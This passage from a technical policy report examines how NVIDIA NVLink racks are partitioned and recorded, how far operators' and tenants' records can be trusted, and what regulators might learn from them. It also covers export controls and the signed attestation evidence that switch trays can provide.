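| Moves tray A to a slot in another partition | Shows zeros for the UIDs at the old slot | Drops tray A's GPUs from the record |

A location-based record shows that the GPUs in certain slots form a group, whichever chips they are. This would suit an inspector who has examined the rack and wants to know how the operator has divided it. But the operator could replace all 36 GPUs without changing the partition's size or slots.

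A UID-based record tracks particular chips, which would suit a regulator who keeps a register of chips and wants to know which of them work together. It would not show which slots the chips occupy, since the operator could move the trays to other free slots in the domain without changing the list of UIDs.

Every partition record contains both a list of locations and a list of UIDs, so a verifier could ask for both. The partition's type shows which list the administrator chose and which one the control plane filled in from what it discovered. NVIDIA's Mission Control, the administration software in the split-rack example, uses UID-based partitions. A new UID in a UID-based partition normally means that an administrator, or software acting for one, added that chip, while in a location-based partition it may only mean that a technician replaced a tray.

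### The operator's view

An operator can query the NMX-Controller for each partition's number, name, type and health, and for the location and UID of every GPU in it. The controller also lists all GPUs in the domain, showing partition number zero for any GPU without a partition, so the operator can find GPUs left idle outside all partitions.

The operator can also query the NMX-Controller for each switch tray's health and the partitions it serves. In an NVL72, the partition list adds little because every GPU connects to every switch chip, so each partition should appear on all nine trays. The list is more useful in an NVL36x2, where a partition may use the switches of only one rack. A partition that appears on switch trays in both racks probably spans them.

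NVIDIA notes that a switch tray can have partitions on its list even if the control plane has not found the tray, because all trays in a rack are supposed to serve the GPUs there. A GPU that is not yet visible can also have a partition number. Evidence for an outside party would therefore need to use the health field or some other marker to separate devices the software has detected from those it only expects.

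For installations with several racks, a program called NMX-Manager collects totals. Sample output from NVIDIA covers seven racks, which would hold 504 GPUs in 126 compute trays if full. It lists 492 GPUs, of which 491 are healthy and one has no NVLink. It also lists 123 trays, and the shortfall of three trays, with four GPUs each, matches the shortfall of 12 GPUs.

The switch figures in the same output provide a partial cross-check. Of the 126 switch chips, 54 have missing links. A single missing tray should leave unused ports on all 18 chips in its rack, so we would expect 54 such chips if three racks had a missing tray or a failed GPU and the other four were complete. Three missing trays from three different racks would fit this count, provided that the failed GPU was in one of those racks.

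An operator who wanted to hide a tray would have to change the switch figures as well as the GPU count. That would make a crude lie easier to catch, but it would do little to stop someone who controls the software that produces both figures. The output also rates all seven domains as healthy, so a regulator who received only the health rating would not learn that GPUs were missing.

### The tenant's view

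A tenant sees much less, mainly through nvidia-smi, a command-line program that runs on the compute trays. For each GPU in a tray, it reports the chassis serial number, the slot, the state of the NVLinks, the cluster UUID of the GPU's domain and the clique ID of its partition.

According to NVIDIA, two GPUs with the same cluster UUID and clique ID belong to the same partition, so they should be able to share memory. If only the cluster UUID matches, they are in the same domain but in different partitions. The clique ID alone doesn't identify a partition, because partition numbers repeat from rack to rack. For example, if two racks use the default partition, both will have GPUs with the clique ID 32766.

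A tenant that rents 36 GPUs can use these identifiers to check that all 36 are in the same partition, but not that the partition contains no other GPUs. If the operator had added a 37th GPU from a tray that the tenant does not rent, the tenant's copy of nvidia-smi would not list it. The operator can see the complete membership, but the tenant would have to trust the operator to report it accurately.

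The two views can be compared through one shared identifier, a long number that nvidia-smi calls the GPU Fabric GUID and the operator's list calls the UID. One tool prints it in hexadecimal and the other in decimal. The short GPU numbers are less reliable. In NVIDIA's example of the split rack, GPU 0 on the compute tray is that tray's second GPU in the switch's list. An auditor with access to both sides could match the long identifiers and check whether the partition contains GPUs that the tenant does not have.

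The tenant's information can also be out of date. When an operator removes a GPU from a partition, nvidia-smi can still show the GPU's fabric state as "completed" and its status as "success". NVIDIA calls this result stale. The result can also be stale after a switch tray reboots or a GPU has an internal error. It becomes reliable again after a GPU reset.

In the split-rack example, NVIDIA lists the identifiers of two compute trays after the administrator has deleted the default partition and filled the two new ones. The GPUs in the second tray still have the deleted partition's clique ID, 32766. Those in the first tray have four different nine-digit clique IDs, as if each GPU were in its own partition. The correct values, 1 and 2, appear only after the administrator resets the GPUs or reboots the trays. A verifier who relied on clique IDs would want to know when the last reset took place.

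In the final output, 17 of the 18 compute trays have the same cluster UUID. The third tray has a different one, although it should match and the switch lists that tray's GPUs with all the others. NVIDIA does not comment on the difference, which may be an editing mistake or a leftover from an earlier configuration. Counting the GPUs with matching UUIDs would give a domain size of 68 instead of 72.

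### Partition records as testimony

An outsider has less reason than the operator to trust these records, because the operator administers the software that produces them and none of these guides describes signing the reports.

The records can also change within seconds, so a report from Monday is poor evidence of how the rack was divided on Tuesday. However, NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs and recommends a maintenance window, and the GPUs need a reset afterwards. An operator could reunite two halves of a rack between inspections, but would probably have to interrupt the work on both.

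A partition record lists the partition's current settings, including its number, its GPUs and their health. In the software that the July 2025 guide covers, the fabric manager saves this record on the switch tray where it runs. If it restarts on the same tray, it restores the partitions. If it crashed during a change, it reverses an unfinished addition or completes an unfinished removal. But if an administrator starts it on a different switch tray, it cannot rebuild the partitions from the saved record. The nine switch trays therefore do not each provide a saved record of how the rack is divided.

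An administrator can also erase the record on purpose. The setting FABRIC_MODE_RESTART is normally 1, and the fabric manager restores its earlier state when it starts. If the administrator changes the setting to 0, then stops and restarts the NMX-Controller, the fabric manager deletes the saved data as it starts. The administrator can then return the setting to 1. If the default partition is on, the rack comes back with all its GPUs in one partition and no user partitions. A factory reset of the switch's operating system also returns the controller to its default state. These functions have ordinary uses, such as preparing a rack for a new customer, but because they exist, a missing record is not evidence that a partition never existed.

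The GPUs don't need the fabric manager to be running all the time. If it crashes or restarts while the switch tray stays on, existing NVLink traffic continues, because the routes are already in the hardware. The software can therefore be absent while the partitions it created are still in use. (A reboot of the whole tray is different, since the tray also carries part of every GPU's traffic.)

On eight-GPU servers with shared switches, traffic between GPUs also continues after the fabric manager stops, so when it restarts, the operator's software has to send it a list of the active partitions. NVIDIA's description does not mention any check of this list against the routes in the switches. Just after a restart, the fabric manager therefore seems to report only the partitions that the operator listed.

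Reading the routes directly would be a better test. On older servers, a tool called nvswitch-audit decodes the routing tables in the switch hardware and prints the number of NVLink connections between each pair of GPUs. On an HGX A100 with all eight GPUs in one partition, every pair has 12. NVIDIA recommends running the tool each time an operator activates or deactivates a partition, which suggests that the company does not regard the fabric manager's own list as sufficient proof of isolation. The tool does not support B200 or B300 servers. It would also need protection from the operator before an outsider could trust its output.

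### Traffic that crosses partition boundaries

A partition confines only NVLink traffic. NVIDIA states that partitioning does not isolate other networks or storage, so two partitions in the same rack can still exchange data over InfiniBand or Ethernet if the operator allows it. An operator could run one training job on both halves of a split GB200 rack, so the size of the largest partition does not limit the size of a training run. At 50 GB per second for each GPU, 36 GPUs can send 1.8 TB per second over the scale-out network, compared with 32.4 TB per second over NVLink. The lower bandwidth would seriously slow tensor parallelism but would affect data parallelism less.

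Another path runs inside the compute trays and does not pass through an NVLink switch. Each Grace CPU has its own memory and connects directly to two GPUs. A feature called Extended GPU Memory (EGM) reserves part of the CPU's memory as extra memory for both GPUs. Their requests to it bypass a stage of address translation that helps keep virtual machines apart. If the operator has put the two GPUs in different partitions, both can still reach this memory. NVIDIA acknowledges that this violates the isolation between them.

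NVIDIA recommends placing both GPUs attached to a CPU in the same partition when EGM is on. Its table of settings is stricter and recommends EGM only for partitions made up of whole compute trays. The guide is inconsistent about whether partitions can share a CPU. Its FAQ says they cannot, but elsewhere it allows as many partitions as there are GPUs. An NVL72 has only 36 CPUs, so 72 single-GPU partitions would have to share them. The FAQ answer is probably best read as advice against sharing CPUs.

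A tenant's neighbour could read or alter data in the shared memory. A regulator might worry that an operator could deliberately use this memory to get around a limit on partition size, by putting one GPU from each pair in partition 1 and the other in partition 2. The control plane would list two separate groups of 36 GPUs, but 36 shared areas of CPU memory would connect them. The guide does not give the speed of this path, and somebody would have to write software to use it, so this is a theoretical workaround rather than a known practice.

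It would not appear in the control plane's partition lists. Administrators turn EGM on or off for each compute tray in that tray's BIOS, the firmware that starts its computer. To rule out this path, a verifier would need either the setting from all 18 trays or a partition list in which no two partitions share a CPU.

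## Whether domain size and partitioning tell a regulator anything useful

A regulator who could trust every partition record would still need a reason to collect them. The case for collecting them rests on four claims:

- The AI work that most concerns regulators needs many tightly coupled chips.
- The size of an NVLink domain tracks that coupling.
- An operator would find the size hard to fake, and a regulator would find it cheap to collect.
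- A law or treaty can attach duties to it.

Domain size and partitioning are each of some use to a regulator. But the largest AI jobs run across hundreds or thousands of domains, so they can infer little about the size of a job from the size of any one domain.

### How tightly AI work couples its chips

O'Gara and colleagues consider high-bandwidth connections essential for training frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models) with current methods. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, also says that large models need very fast links between chips, "at least currently".

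A cluster used for a large training run is usually much larger than an NVLink domain. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack has a peak speed of about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, one rack of 72 GPUs would need 44 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and finishing in about five months would take 100 racks. The racks would exchange data over InfiniBand or Ethernet, so this traffic would not pass through any NVLink switch.

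Lower thresholds and faster chips bring the two scales closer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which ten GB200 racks could reach in the same five months. NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin rack at about 2.5 quintillion operations per second for training in its four-bit format. If a developer could train a whole model that way, again at 40% of the peak, a single rack would pass the European threshold in about four months. *Keep the Future Human* anticipates the problem that a fixed limit on computing catches smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually individual GPUs, as hardware gets faster.

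Training methods may also come to need less coupling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are still small compared with DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. But the argument weakens even if developers keep fast links inside domains and use slow ones only between them, as large training runs already do.

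Domain size is more closely tied to serving models than to training them. SemiAnalysis' comparison showed how much more a GPU can produce in a 72-GPU rack than in an eight-GPU server. A regulator worried about how cheaply someone could run many copies of a large model would therefore learn something from domain size, though most existing compute thresholds concern training.

### A cluster of 100,000 GPUs

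Domain size shows which product an operator bought but gives almost no information about how many units the operator has. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs consists of about 1,389 NVL72 racks or 12,500 eight-GPU servers. If the operator bought racks, each domain has 72 GPUs, the same number that a university with a single rack would report.

A regulator could add up the domains, and the total would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show whether the racks work on one job. The same 1,389 racks could be training one model or serving thousands of unrelated customers, depending on the scale-out network and the software that schedules the work.

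The 2023 US order, which the government revoked in January 2025, applied its bandwidth threshold to the scale-out network. According to Ansari, it required reports from cloud providers whose clusters exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking bandwidth. The single 400-gigabit network card that serves each GPU in a GB200 rack has four times the threshold bandwidth, even without NVLink. At 2.5 quadrillion operations per second each, 40,000 GPUs would reach the computing threshold whether they were in 556 GB200 racks or in eight-GPU servers.

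The way an operator divides a domain doesn't reveal what the tenants are doing. A partition of 36 GPUs could be used to serve a chatbot, run a weather model or train an AI model. Ansari describes classifiers that used other measurements, such as power consumption and network traffic, to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

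Standard domain sizes also change too quickly to make good legal thresholds. A rule written in 2023 for domains of more than eight GPUs would have exempted every standard H100 server. By late 2026 it would cover every NVL72, including one that a hospital rents for medical imaging. Raising the limit to 72 would exempt both the GB200 rack and the newer Vera Rubin rack, which runs models several times as fast.

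A regulator could revise the number with each hardware generation, as governments already revise chip thresholds, but it would first have to decide what the number should measure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications for training as an unsolved problem.

### Cheap records and reliable ones

Collecting these records takes little extra work because the control plane already produces them. Ansari notes that cloud providers already collect data on GPU networking topology, along with chip-hours and power use, for billing and fraud detection. He rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. Its main gap is coverage, because each provider sees only its own customers, and it misses companies that run their own data centres.

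It is harder to argue that the records are difficult to fake. A GB200 NVL72 has no free switch ports for a 73rd GPU, so the hardware limits what an operator can build, but the operator could still alter the figures its own software reports. Whether signed evidence could solve this problem is a separate question.

Operators have little motive to alter the reported domain size and partitioning today, because nothing depends on these reports. They would have a motive if a law imposed burdens on large domains, so the reports' current accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate they would be under regulation.

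### Proposals to check or limit connections

O'Gara and colleagues use the term "verifiable cluster configuration" for several related ideas. The mildest would let a developer prove, or an auditor find out, which accelerators took part in a training run. That would help check the developer's reported computing without restricting anything.

A stricter option is a fixed set, in which the manufacturer or some other authority would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each one to communicate at high speed only with the others. The chips would disable themselves if they detected changed firmware or an extra chip. O'Gara and colleagues think replacing broken units would be difficult in practice, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a legitimate repair looks much like tampering.

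An adjustable cap would avoid fixing the membership in advance. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check other chips' identities before exchanging data. It would also limit how many chips it could communicate with, or the total bandwidth between them, and only a regulator or another trusted body could raise that limit. The chips might encrypt all their outgoing traffic, so whoever issued the decryption keys would control which chips could work together.

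In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most US export controls on commercial technology, invited comments on an exemption for chips with built-in limits. Its example was a high-bandwidth domain of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange no more than 1 GB per second with the outside in at least one direction. In this example, each device might sign messages to the others with a private key held in tamper-proof hardware.

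A limit of one gigabyte per second would severely restrict ordinary training. Suppose two pods each train a copy of a trillion-parameter model and exchange two bytes per parameter after each step. Sending the 2,000 GB would take 33 minutes at that rate. The 72 network cards of a GB200 rack could send it in under a second.

Training methods that communicate less often could get around much of this. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described one called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips exchange updates about once every 500 steps. If each step takes ten seconds, the pods have 83 minutes between exchanges, which is ample time for a 33-minute transfer. Nobody has publicly shown that such methods work for a frontier model, but they could quickly make a carefully chosen limit ineffective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts modest near-term benefits from fixed sets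 and warns that their effectiveness may diminish rapidly for this reason.

NVLink switches would bear on these proposals in different ways:

| Proposal | What NVLink switches could contribute |
|---|---|
| Proving which chips took part in a training run | A list of the chips in each domain, but no link between one domain and another |
| Fixed set | Evidence of which chips are in the pod, if the pod is an NVLink domain, but not of traffic leaving through network cards |
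| Cap on the number of connected chips | A useful count only if the rule defines "connected" as connected by NVLink |
| Cap on total bandwidth | Evidence about most of the bandwidth, but not the part that joins racks |

The definition of "connected" could determine whether a cap has any effect. A limit of 1,000 chips connected by NVLink would not affect any NVIDIA product on sale, but the same limit on chips connected by InfiniBand would affect most large training clusters.

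A cap on total bandwidth has the opposite problem. The GPUs in a GB200 rack can send 64.8 terabytes per second over NVLink and 3.6 over the scale-out network, so NVLink accounts for 95% of the total. An operator could meet the cap by giving up some NVLink speed while keeping all the bandwidth that connects its racks into a larger cluster.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an attack that would need only a handful of compromised chips. An operator could divide a job among supposedly separate clusters, let each train its own copy of the model, and use the compromised chips to pass the averaged corrections between them. The job could then exceed the legal limit even if the record of every domain's size was accurate.

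None of these limits exists in a product. Ansari rates chip-level networking restrictions as speculative, though he thinks regulators could soon limit cluster size through external infrastructure. He also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training without harming legitimate supercomputing. The 1 GB per second figure in the US proposal is an example the agency offered for comment, and nobody has shown that it is right.

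### What happened to the 2022 interconnect threshold

The United States has already tried using interconnect speed to decide which chip exports to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the interconnect threshold as 600 GB per second, counting traffic in both directions between the chip and any other chip except memory. The requirement applied only to chips that also exceeded a processing-speed threshold, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either speed.

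NVIDIA made versions of its chips for China with less NVLink bandwidth. The A100 had exactly 600 GB per second, while the A800 had 400 and the same arithmetic speed. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, with bandwidth cut from 900 GB per second to 400.

The A100 and A800 both went into ordinary eight-GPU servers. A switch that reported only domain size would have shown the same value for both, without revealing the property that the rule controlled.

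Chinese developers trained capable models on A800s. Baichuan's technical report on its Baichuan 2 models (2023) describes a cluster of 1,024 A800s in which each GPU sustained more than 180 trillion operations per second, or 58% of its peak. Those models had only 7 and 13 billion parameters, so training them was not a hard test of the A800's slower links.

DeepSeek-V3 was a harder case. The company's technical report (2024) describes training the 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. At eight GPUs per server, the cluster had 256 separate NVLink domains. DeepSeek later built R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, on V3.

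DeepSeek's engineers did have to work around the slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism during training, sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for moving data. A less skilled team might have lost much more performance. So the threshold probably made training harder for some developers, but it didn't keep DeepSeek from training a model close to the frontier.

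The US government had dropped the threshold more than a year before V3 appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the new rule, attributes the decision to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. The rule itself explains that the agency had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". (One of its replies to commenters states that the bandwidth parameter remains, but the new thresholds do not use it.)

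The 2023 thresholds are based on how much a chip can compute. Total processing performance is, roughly, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence however slow its links are. The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992.

A second test, performance density, divides the score by the area of the chip, which stops buyers from substituting many small chips for one large one. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density test would capture the A800 and H800, but by this arithmetic, removing the bandwidth condition was enough to capture both chips.

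NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite trade-off. It kept the H100's full 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth but had only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. This brought link speed back into export policy, again as a property of a single chip that a regulator can read from a datasheet without knowing how the chips are wired together.

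The newest controls concentrate on customers and destinations. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported on an interim final rule that increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 19, 2026 to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US.

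These conditions depend on who gets the computing, how much they get and where the chips are, so a data centre could satisfy or violate them with domains of any size. But checking the condition about remote customers requires evidence of tenancy, and partition records can supply some of it.

### Large systems without NVLink

A census of NVLink domains would miss China's most powerful home-grown systems, because they don't use NVSwitch. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, more than five times as many chips as in an NVL72, in one scale-up network that uses Huawei's own links and switches.

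SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's system performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB200 rack. Huawei's system is therefore about 1.7 times as fast, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Even if a treaty covered both companies' networks, comparing the number of chips would greatly exaggerate Huawei's advantage in speed.

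The difference is even larger for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei announced in September 2025 for release in late 2026. It would join 8,192 chips, about 114 times as many as an NVL72. By the companies' own figures for eight-bit arithmetic, the system would be about as fast as 22 GB200 racks. A regulator would probably care much more about that computing power than about whether the chips formed one domain or 22.

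This problem extends beyond China. A census of NVLink domains in the United States would omit some of the country's largest scale-up systems, because Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips in one pod over its own network.

The gap would weaken a treaty more than a domestic law. An American regulator can require different evidence from each company it oversees. Under a treaty between the United States and China, one side might offer evidence from NVLink switches while much of the other side's computing ran on hardware that doesn't use them. Export controls make this more likely by pushing Chinese operators towards domestic chips.

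### When better algorithms need fewer racks

Hardware counts also become less informative as developers learn to do more with the same computing. Ansari lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to governing AI through computing. He cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to get a more capable model while staying below a training threshold. For example, a developer can transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or use more computing each time the finished model answers a question.

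At the speeds assumed earlier, 100 GB200 racks could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. They hold 7,200 GPUs, or 7% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, 33 racks could reach the same capability in the same time after one year, and 11 could after two. Each domain would still contain 72 GPUs.

Hardware still matters as algorithms improve, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing. A company's total stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to its future progress than the computing used for its latest model. This is a reason to count chips, but a much weaker reason to track how many of them share an NVLink domain, since a research team can run many small experiments on separate servers.

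### Uses that remain

The simplest use of domain records is a census of racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale AI computing as thousands of chips working for several months, and aims, among other things, to account for the use of known data centres. Domain records could make such an account harder to falsify by omission. If an operator declares 1,389 racks but submits attestation reports from only 95,000 GPUs, the switches' records would show about 5,000 more GPUs, and an auditor would know which racks to ask about.

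The census covers only racks that the auditor knows of. Finding a hidden data centre takes other methods, such as intelligence work, whistleblowers and power monitoring. Within a declared site, though, the switches are a better check on selective reporting than the GPUs alone.

Lists of GPU identifiers could also help check a declared inventory. Suppose an exporter gets a licence to ship 20 racks to Malaysia, and the regulator records the identifiers of their 1,440 GPUs. A year later, the regulator could compare that register with the identifiers that the racks' switches report. If four GPUs from one slot were missing, the operator might have sent a faulty tray for repair or sold it to a restricted buyer, and the regulator could ask for the paperwork. Ansari considers chip registries feasible in the near term. This check needs the chips' identities and would work equally well with domains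 of eight or 72 GPUs.

Partition records could support know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who its customers are. If a provider declared that a Chinese-owned customer rents 72 GPUs, an auditor could look for that customer's partitions across all the provider's racks. The records identify partitions by number, so the auditor would also need the provider's contracts and billing data to match them to customers. The records would help least where the operator leaves its racks undivided and separates customers by other means. A customer can also spread its work over several providers, as Ansari notes, or hide its ownership behind a shell company, and partition records would not reveal either.

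A partition limits which chips can share one tightly coupled job. This could matter to a regulator who wanted to limit how fast very large models can be served.

Four Rubin GPUs can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so a regulator would have to cap partitions at three GPUs or fewer to keep such a model from fitting in one. Any higher cap would mainly affect speed and cost.

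## What a switch tray signs today

A census of racks, an inventory check and a cap on partition size would all rely on records from switches that the operator runs. A GB200 switch tray can answer a verifier's nonce with signed evidence that the operator should not be able to forge, but this evidence covers only the tray's own firmware and how its operating system booted.

### Six keys in every tray

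NVIDIA gives each of the tray's main components an external root of trust (eRoT), a separate security chip that holds signing keys. The eRoT authenticates its component's firmware during boot and can later report hashes of it. Two flash memories store copies of that firmware, and the eRoT measures both copies and its own firmware.

Each tray has five eRoTs. Two serve the NVSwitch chips and one serves the baseboard management controller (BMC). Another serves an FPGA, a chip whose circuits depend on a file called a bitstream. The fifth protects the boot firmware of the tray's main processor, which runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system for switches. On the leader switch, this processor also runs the fabric manager.

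A sixth key covers the processor's boot settings and its bootloaders, the small programs that load the operating system. This key is in another security chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

| Component | What the evidence covers | What holds the key | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Firmware image | The BMC's eRoT | SPDM report |
| FPGA | Bitstream | The FPGA's eRoT | SPDM report |
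| Main processor | Boot firmware (UEFI, the modern form of BIOS) | The processor's eRoT | SPDM report |
| Two NVSwitch chips | Firmware image | One eRoT per chip | One SPDM report per chip |
| NVOS | Bootloaders and some UEFI settings | The TPM | TPM quote |

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a chip. Inside the tray, SPDM messages travel over MCTP, a protocol for management traffic between the parts of one machine. A TPM quote is a signed summary of what a computer loaded as it started. SPDM reports and TPM quotes both use SHA-384 hashes and ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve. For a full rack of nine switch trays, a verifier would collect 45 SPDM reports and nine TPM quotes.

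### From a nonce to a signed result

Suppose an auditor wants evidence about the first NVSwitch chip in a tray. The procedure that NVIDIA documents goes like this:

1. The auditor generates a 256-bit nonce and connects to the BMC through its dedicated Ethernet socket. The BMC offers Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware, and the auditor has to log in.
2. The auditor asks which components can attest. The BMC returns five names, one for each eRoT.
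3. The auditor downloads the certificate chain for the first NVSwitch's eRoT.
4. The auditor sends the nonce and requests all of that eRoT's measurements.
5. The BMC starts a background task and passes the request to the eRoT, which signs its measurements together with the nonce.
6. When the task is complete, the auditor downloads the measurements and signature as one block of encoded data.
7. On a separate computer, the auditor checks the result in the same way as a GPU's report.

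The BMC relays all the evidence, including the evidence about its own firmware. A compromised BMC could block or delay a report, but it does not have the eRoTs' keys, so it could not change one without invalidating the signature.

The operator decides who gets access because it runs the management network and issues the accounts. An auditor therefore needs either a login or the operator's help. The operator can request a report with the auditor's nonce and forward it, which is enough for most purposes because the auditor can still detect an old or edited report. If the operator refuses, the auditor gets no evidence.

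NVOS also provides the same SPDM reports, but requests through it don't have to include a nonce. If the requester omits the nonce, the BMC generates one. An auditor should reject such a report because it could be old.

### The TPM quote comes by another route

The BMC cannot supply the TPM quote, so the auditor has to request it from NVOS through two other Ethernet sockets connected to the main processor. The auditor also needs a login, or an administrator who generates the quote and copies the file out.

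As the tray starts, it hashes each piece of boot software or group of settings before using it. It adds the hash to one of the TPM's platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and their order. A malicious bootloader could not remove its own hash from the record, because the firmware added it before the bootloader ran. The registers return to their starting values only when the tray restarts. To produce a quote, the TPM signs the values of the requested registers together with the nonce.

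The quote is less informative about bootloaders than the list of attested components suggests. The table of TPM measurements that NVIDIA (2025) published in December has reference values only for registers 0 and 7. Register 0 covers the core boot firmware, and register 7 covers the Secure Boot policy. Secure Boot makes the firmware refuse bootloaders without an accepted signature. The hashes of the bootloaders go into register 4, so an auditor would receive a signed value for them but no reference value from NVIDIA to compare it with.

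Register 7 partly makes up for this. If it shows that Secure Boot was on with the expected keys, the bootloader must have had an acceptable signature. The auditor could also compare register 4 across nine trays with the same software release, which would expose one altered tray but not the same alteration in all nine.

The auditor also has to specify the right registers. The sample command in NVIDIA's switch manual requests registers 1 and 2, neither of which has a reference value. It uses the number 12 as the nonce, so an operator could easily have prepared a quote in advance.

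Every key that signs this evidence has a certificate chain ending at an NVIDIA authority. According to NVIDIA, its root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies one at the factory, which certifies the TPM's signing key in the tray. The TPM's manufacturer certifies a different key in the same chip, but that key can only decrypt, so it cannot sign a quote.

Recent versions of NVOS also let the owner import its own attestation certificate. An operator could use this to manage its own equipment, but a verifier who distrusts the operator should insist on the NVIDIA certificate.

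### Reference values in the CoRIM format

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in Concise Reference Integrity Manifests (CoRIMs). A CoRIM contains one or more concise module identifiers (CoMIDs), each listing the reference values for one type of component. The files use a compact binary encoding called CBOR and a matching signature format called COSE.

A worked example on the IETF's wiki shows the contents of the CoRIM for one of NVIDIA's network cards. The file contains a single CoMID with five expected values: a format version and four hashes.

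The switch tray has three CoRIMs because NVIDIA updates its firmware in three packages. One package contains both the BMC and FPGA images, so a tray whose BMC and FPGA images come from different releases may fail the check even though both are genuine. The two NVSwitch chips share one CoMID because they are supposed to run the same firmware.

The auditor first checks the CoRIM's signature. According to NVIDIA, the signature's certificate chain has three levels: a root authority for all CoRIMs, an authority for the product, and the signer of the file. The auditor then compares each measurement with the reference value that has the same index number, and ignores measurements with no matching reference value.

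An eRoT in the switch tray returns 64 measurements. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, 28 have reference values, 24 are reserved or obsolete, and 12 contain details such as serial numbers, version numbers and build dates. The 28 include hashes of the firmware and of the fuses that stop anyone from reinstalling old versions. They also include how many times someone has installed a debug token, which presumably unlocks functions for troubleshooting.

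A firmware update can cause a mismatch without any tampering. After an update, the tray takes a few minutes to copy the new firmware to the second flash memory. The reference values assume that both copies are identical, so a report made during that time would fail the comparison.

Outsiders may have trouble getting the tray's reference values. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network cards and the BlueField-3 processor as having CoRIMs on the public reference service, but not the switch tray. The tray's values come with its firmware releases, so an auditor might have to ask NVIDIA or the operator for them. Because the file is signed, the operator could not alter it, but could still hand over a genuine file for an outdated release with known security flaws, so the auditor would also need to know which release is current.

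The format is still changing. NVIDIA follows the sixth draft of the specification, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, which had reached its twelfth draft by November 1, 2026. In the IETF's example, the reader has to strip two outer labels from NVIDIA's file because a later draft removed them. This inconveniences anyone writing verification software but does not affect what the measurements mean.

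### What stays the same when the partitions change

The measurements NVIDIA lists for the switch tray describe which firmware and boot software the tray runs, along with related keys, fuses and settings. None of them is a routing table, a list of partition members or a list of attached GPUs.

Suppose an operator runs all 72 GPUs in a rack as one partition on Monday, then splits them into two partitions of 36 on Tuesday. An auditor collects all 54 pieces of evidence on both days. The nonces and signatures differ, but the firmware and boot measurements should be identical, because nobody has updated or restarted anything. The evidence should also look the same if the operator removes all 18 compute trays and leaves the switch trays running with no GPUs.

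NVIDIA can publish a reference hash for a firmware release in advance because every customer installs the same file, but it cannot do so for a partition that a customer has yet to create. This limitation is common in network equipment. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), for example, describes a workflow for checking the firmware and software installed on such devices.

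The two measurements that come closest to describing a layout, the eRoT's serial number and a "tray enumeration ID", have no reference values. NVIDIA does not explain the enumeration ID, which might number the eRoTs within a tray or the trays within a rack. Either measurement would help identify switch hardware, but not a GPU.

The signed reports let an auditor count switches. If nine trays return valid reports from 18 different NVSwitch eRoTs, the operator has at least 18 genuine NVSwitch assemblies, which have enough ports for a full GB200 rack. As with the GPUs' own reports, this count is only a lower bound, and it does not show that the switches are in the same rack.

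### The newest manuals and the Vera Rubin switch

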